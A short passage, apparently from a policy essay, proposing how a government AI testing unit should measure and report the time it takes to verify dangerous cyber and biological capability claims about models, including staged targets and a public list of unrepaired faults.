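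Time to first verified assessment is the most informative measure. It runs from when the signal arrives until the testers report a result they have reproduced, with the model version, the token budget and their confidence. A day is realistic for cyber claims, judging by GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. Biological claims will take longer, because a model can't check its own answer by running it, so they need a separate target. The inspector has to score accuracy as well as speed, or the testers could meet the target by using a small token budget and reporting that they found nothing.

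The unit should time each stage separately, as with the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks. It should publish how often it met each target, but keep the sealed cases secret. It should also send the legislature a list of unrepaired faults, naming the official responsible for each. Britain had a similar list after Cygnus, but few people outside government could see it.
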